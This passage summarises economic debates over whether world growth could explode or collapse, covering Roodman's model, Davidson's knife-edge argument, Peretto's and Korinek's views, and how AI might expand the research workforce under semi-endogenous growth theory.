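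Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than traditional theory and the last two centuries suggest, which is a more modest claim than that an explosion is coming. AI might greatly accelerate growth, or a growing economy might destroy something it depends on and collapse.

The fit itself supports only the prospect of explosion, not that of collapse. Under it, the chance of escaping an explosion is about 10⁻⁶⁹, so the modeled economy almost cannot collapse. The reasons to worry about collapse may be good, but they come from the depletion simulation and from risks that Roodman adds from general knowledge, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

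The evidence that growth rates can change is much better. World growth is now about a hundred times as fast as it was during most of the farming era, and growth at the frontier has been steady for less than 2% of the time since farming began. Economists have also found it hard to explain why growth should stay steady. Davidson found that in most models that try to explain technological progress, growth is exponential only if some constant has exactly the right value. Growth explodes if the constant is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower.

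One exception is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms spread research spending more thinly and so keep growth from accelerating. But the model also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite, which is implausible. Korinek is less troubled by exact conditions. He argues that any theory that makes predictions has to impose some, and that they should be judged on whether they are plausible and fit the evidence.

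Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Davidson considers the best explanation of recent growth, doesn't predict that today's growth will last either, because population growth is slowing. Davidson therefore expects growth to slow this century unless AI makes a large contribution. If it does, the theory allows growth to accelerate, because AI systems could expand the research workforce much faster than falling birth rates shrink it.
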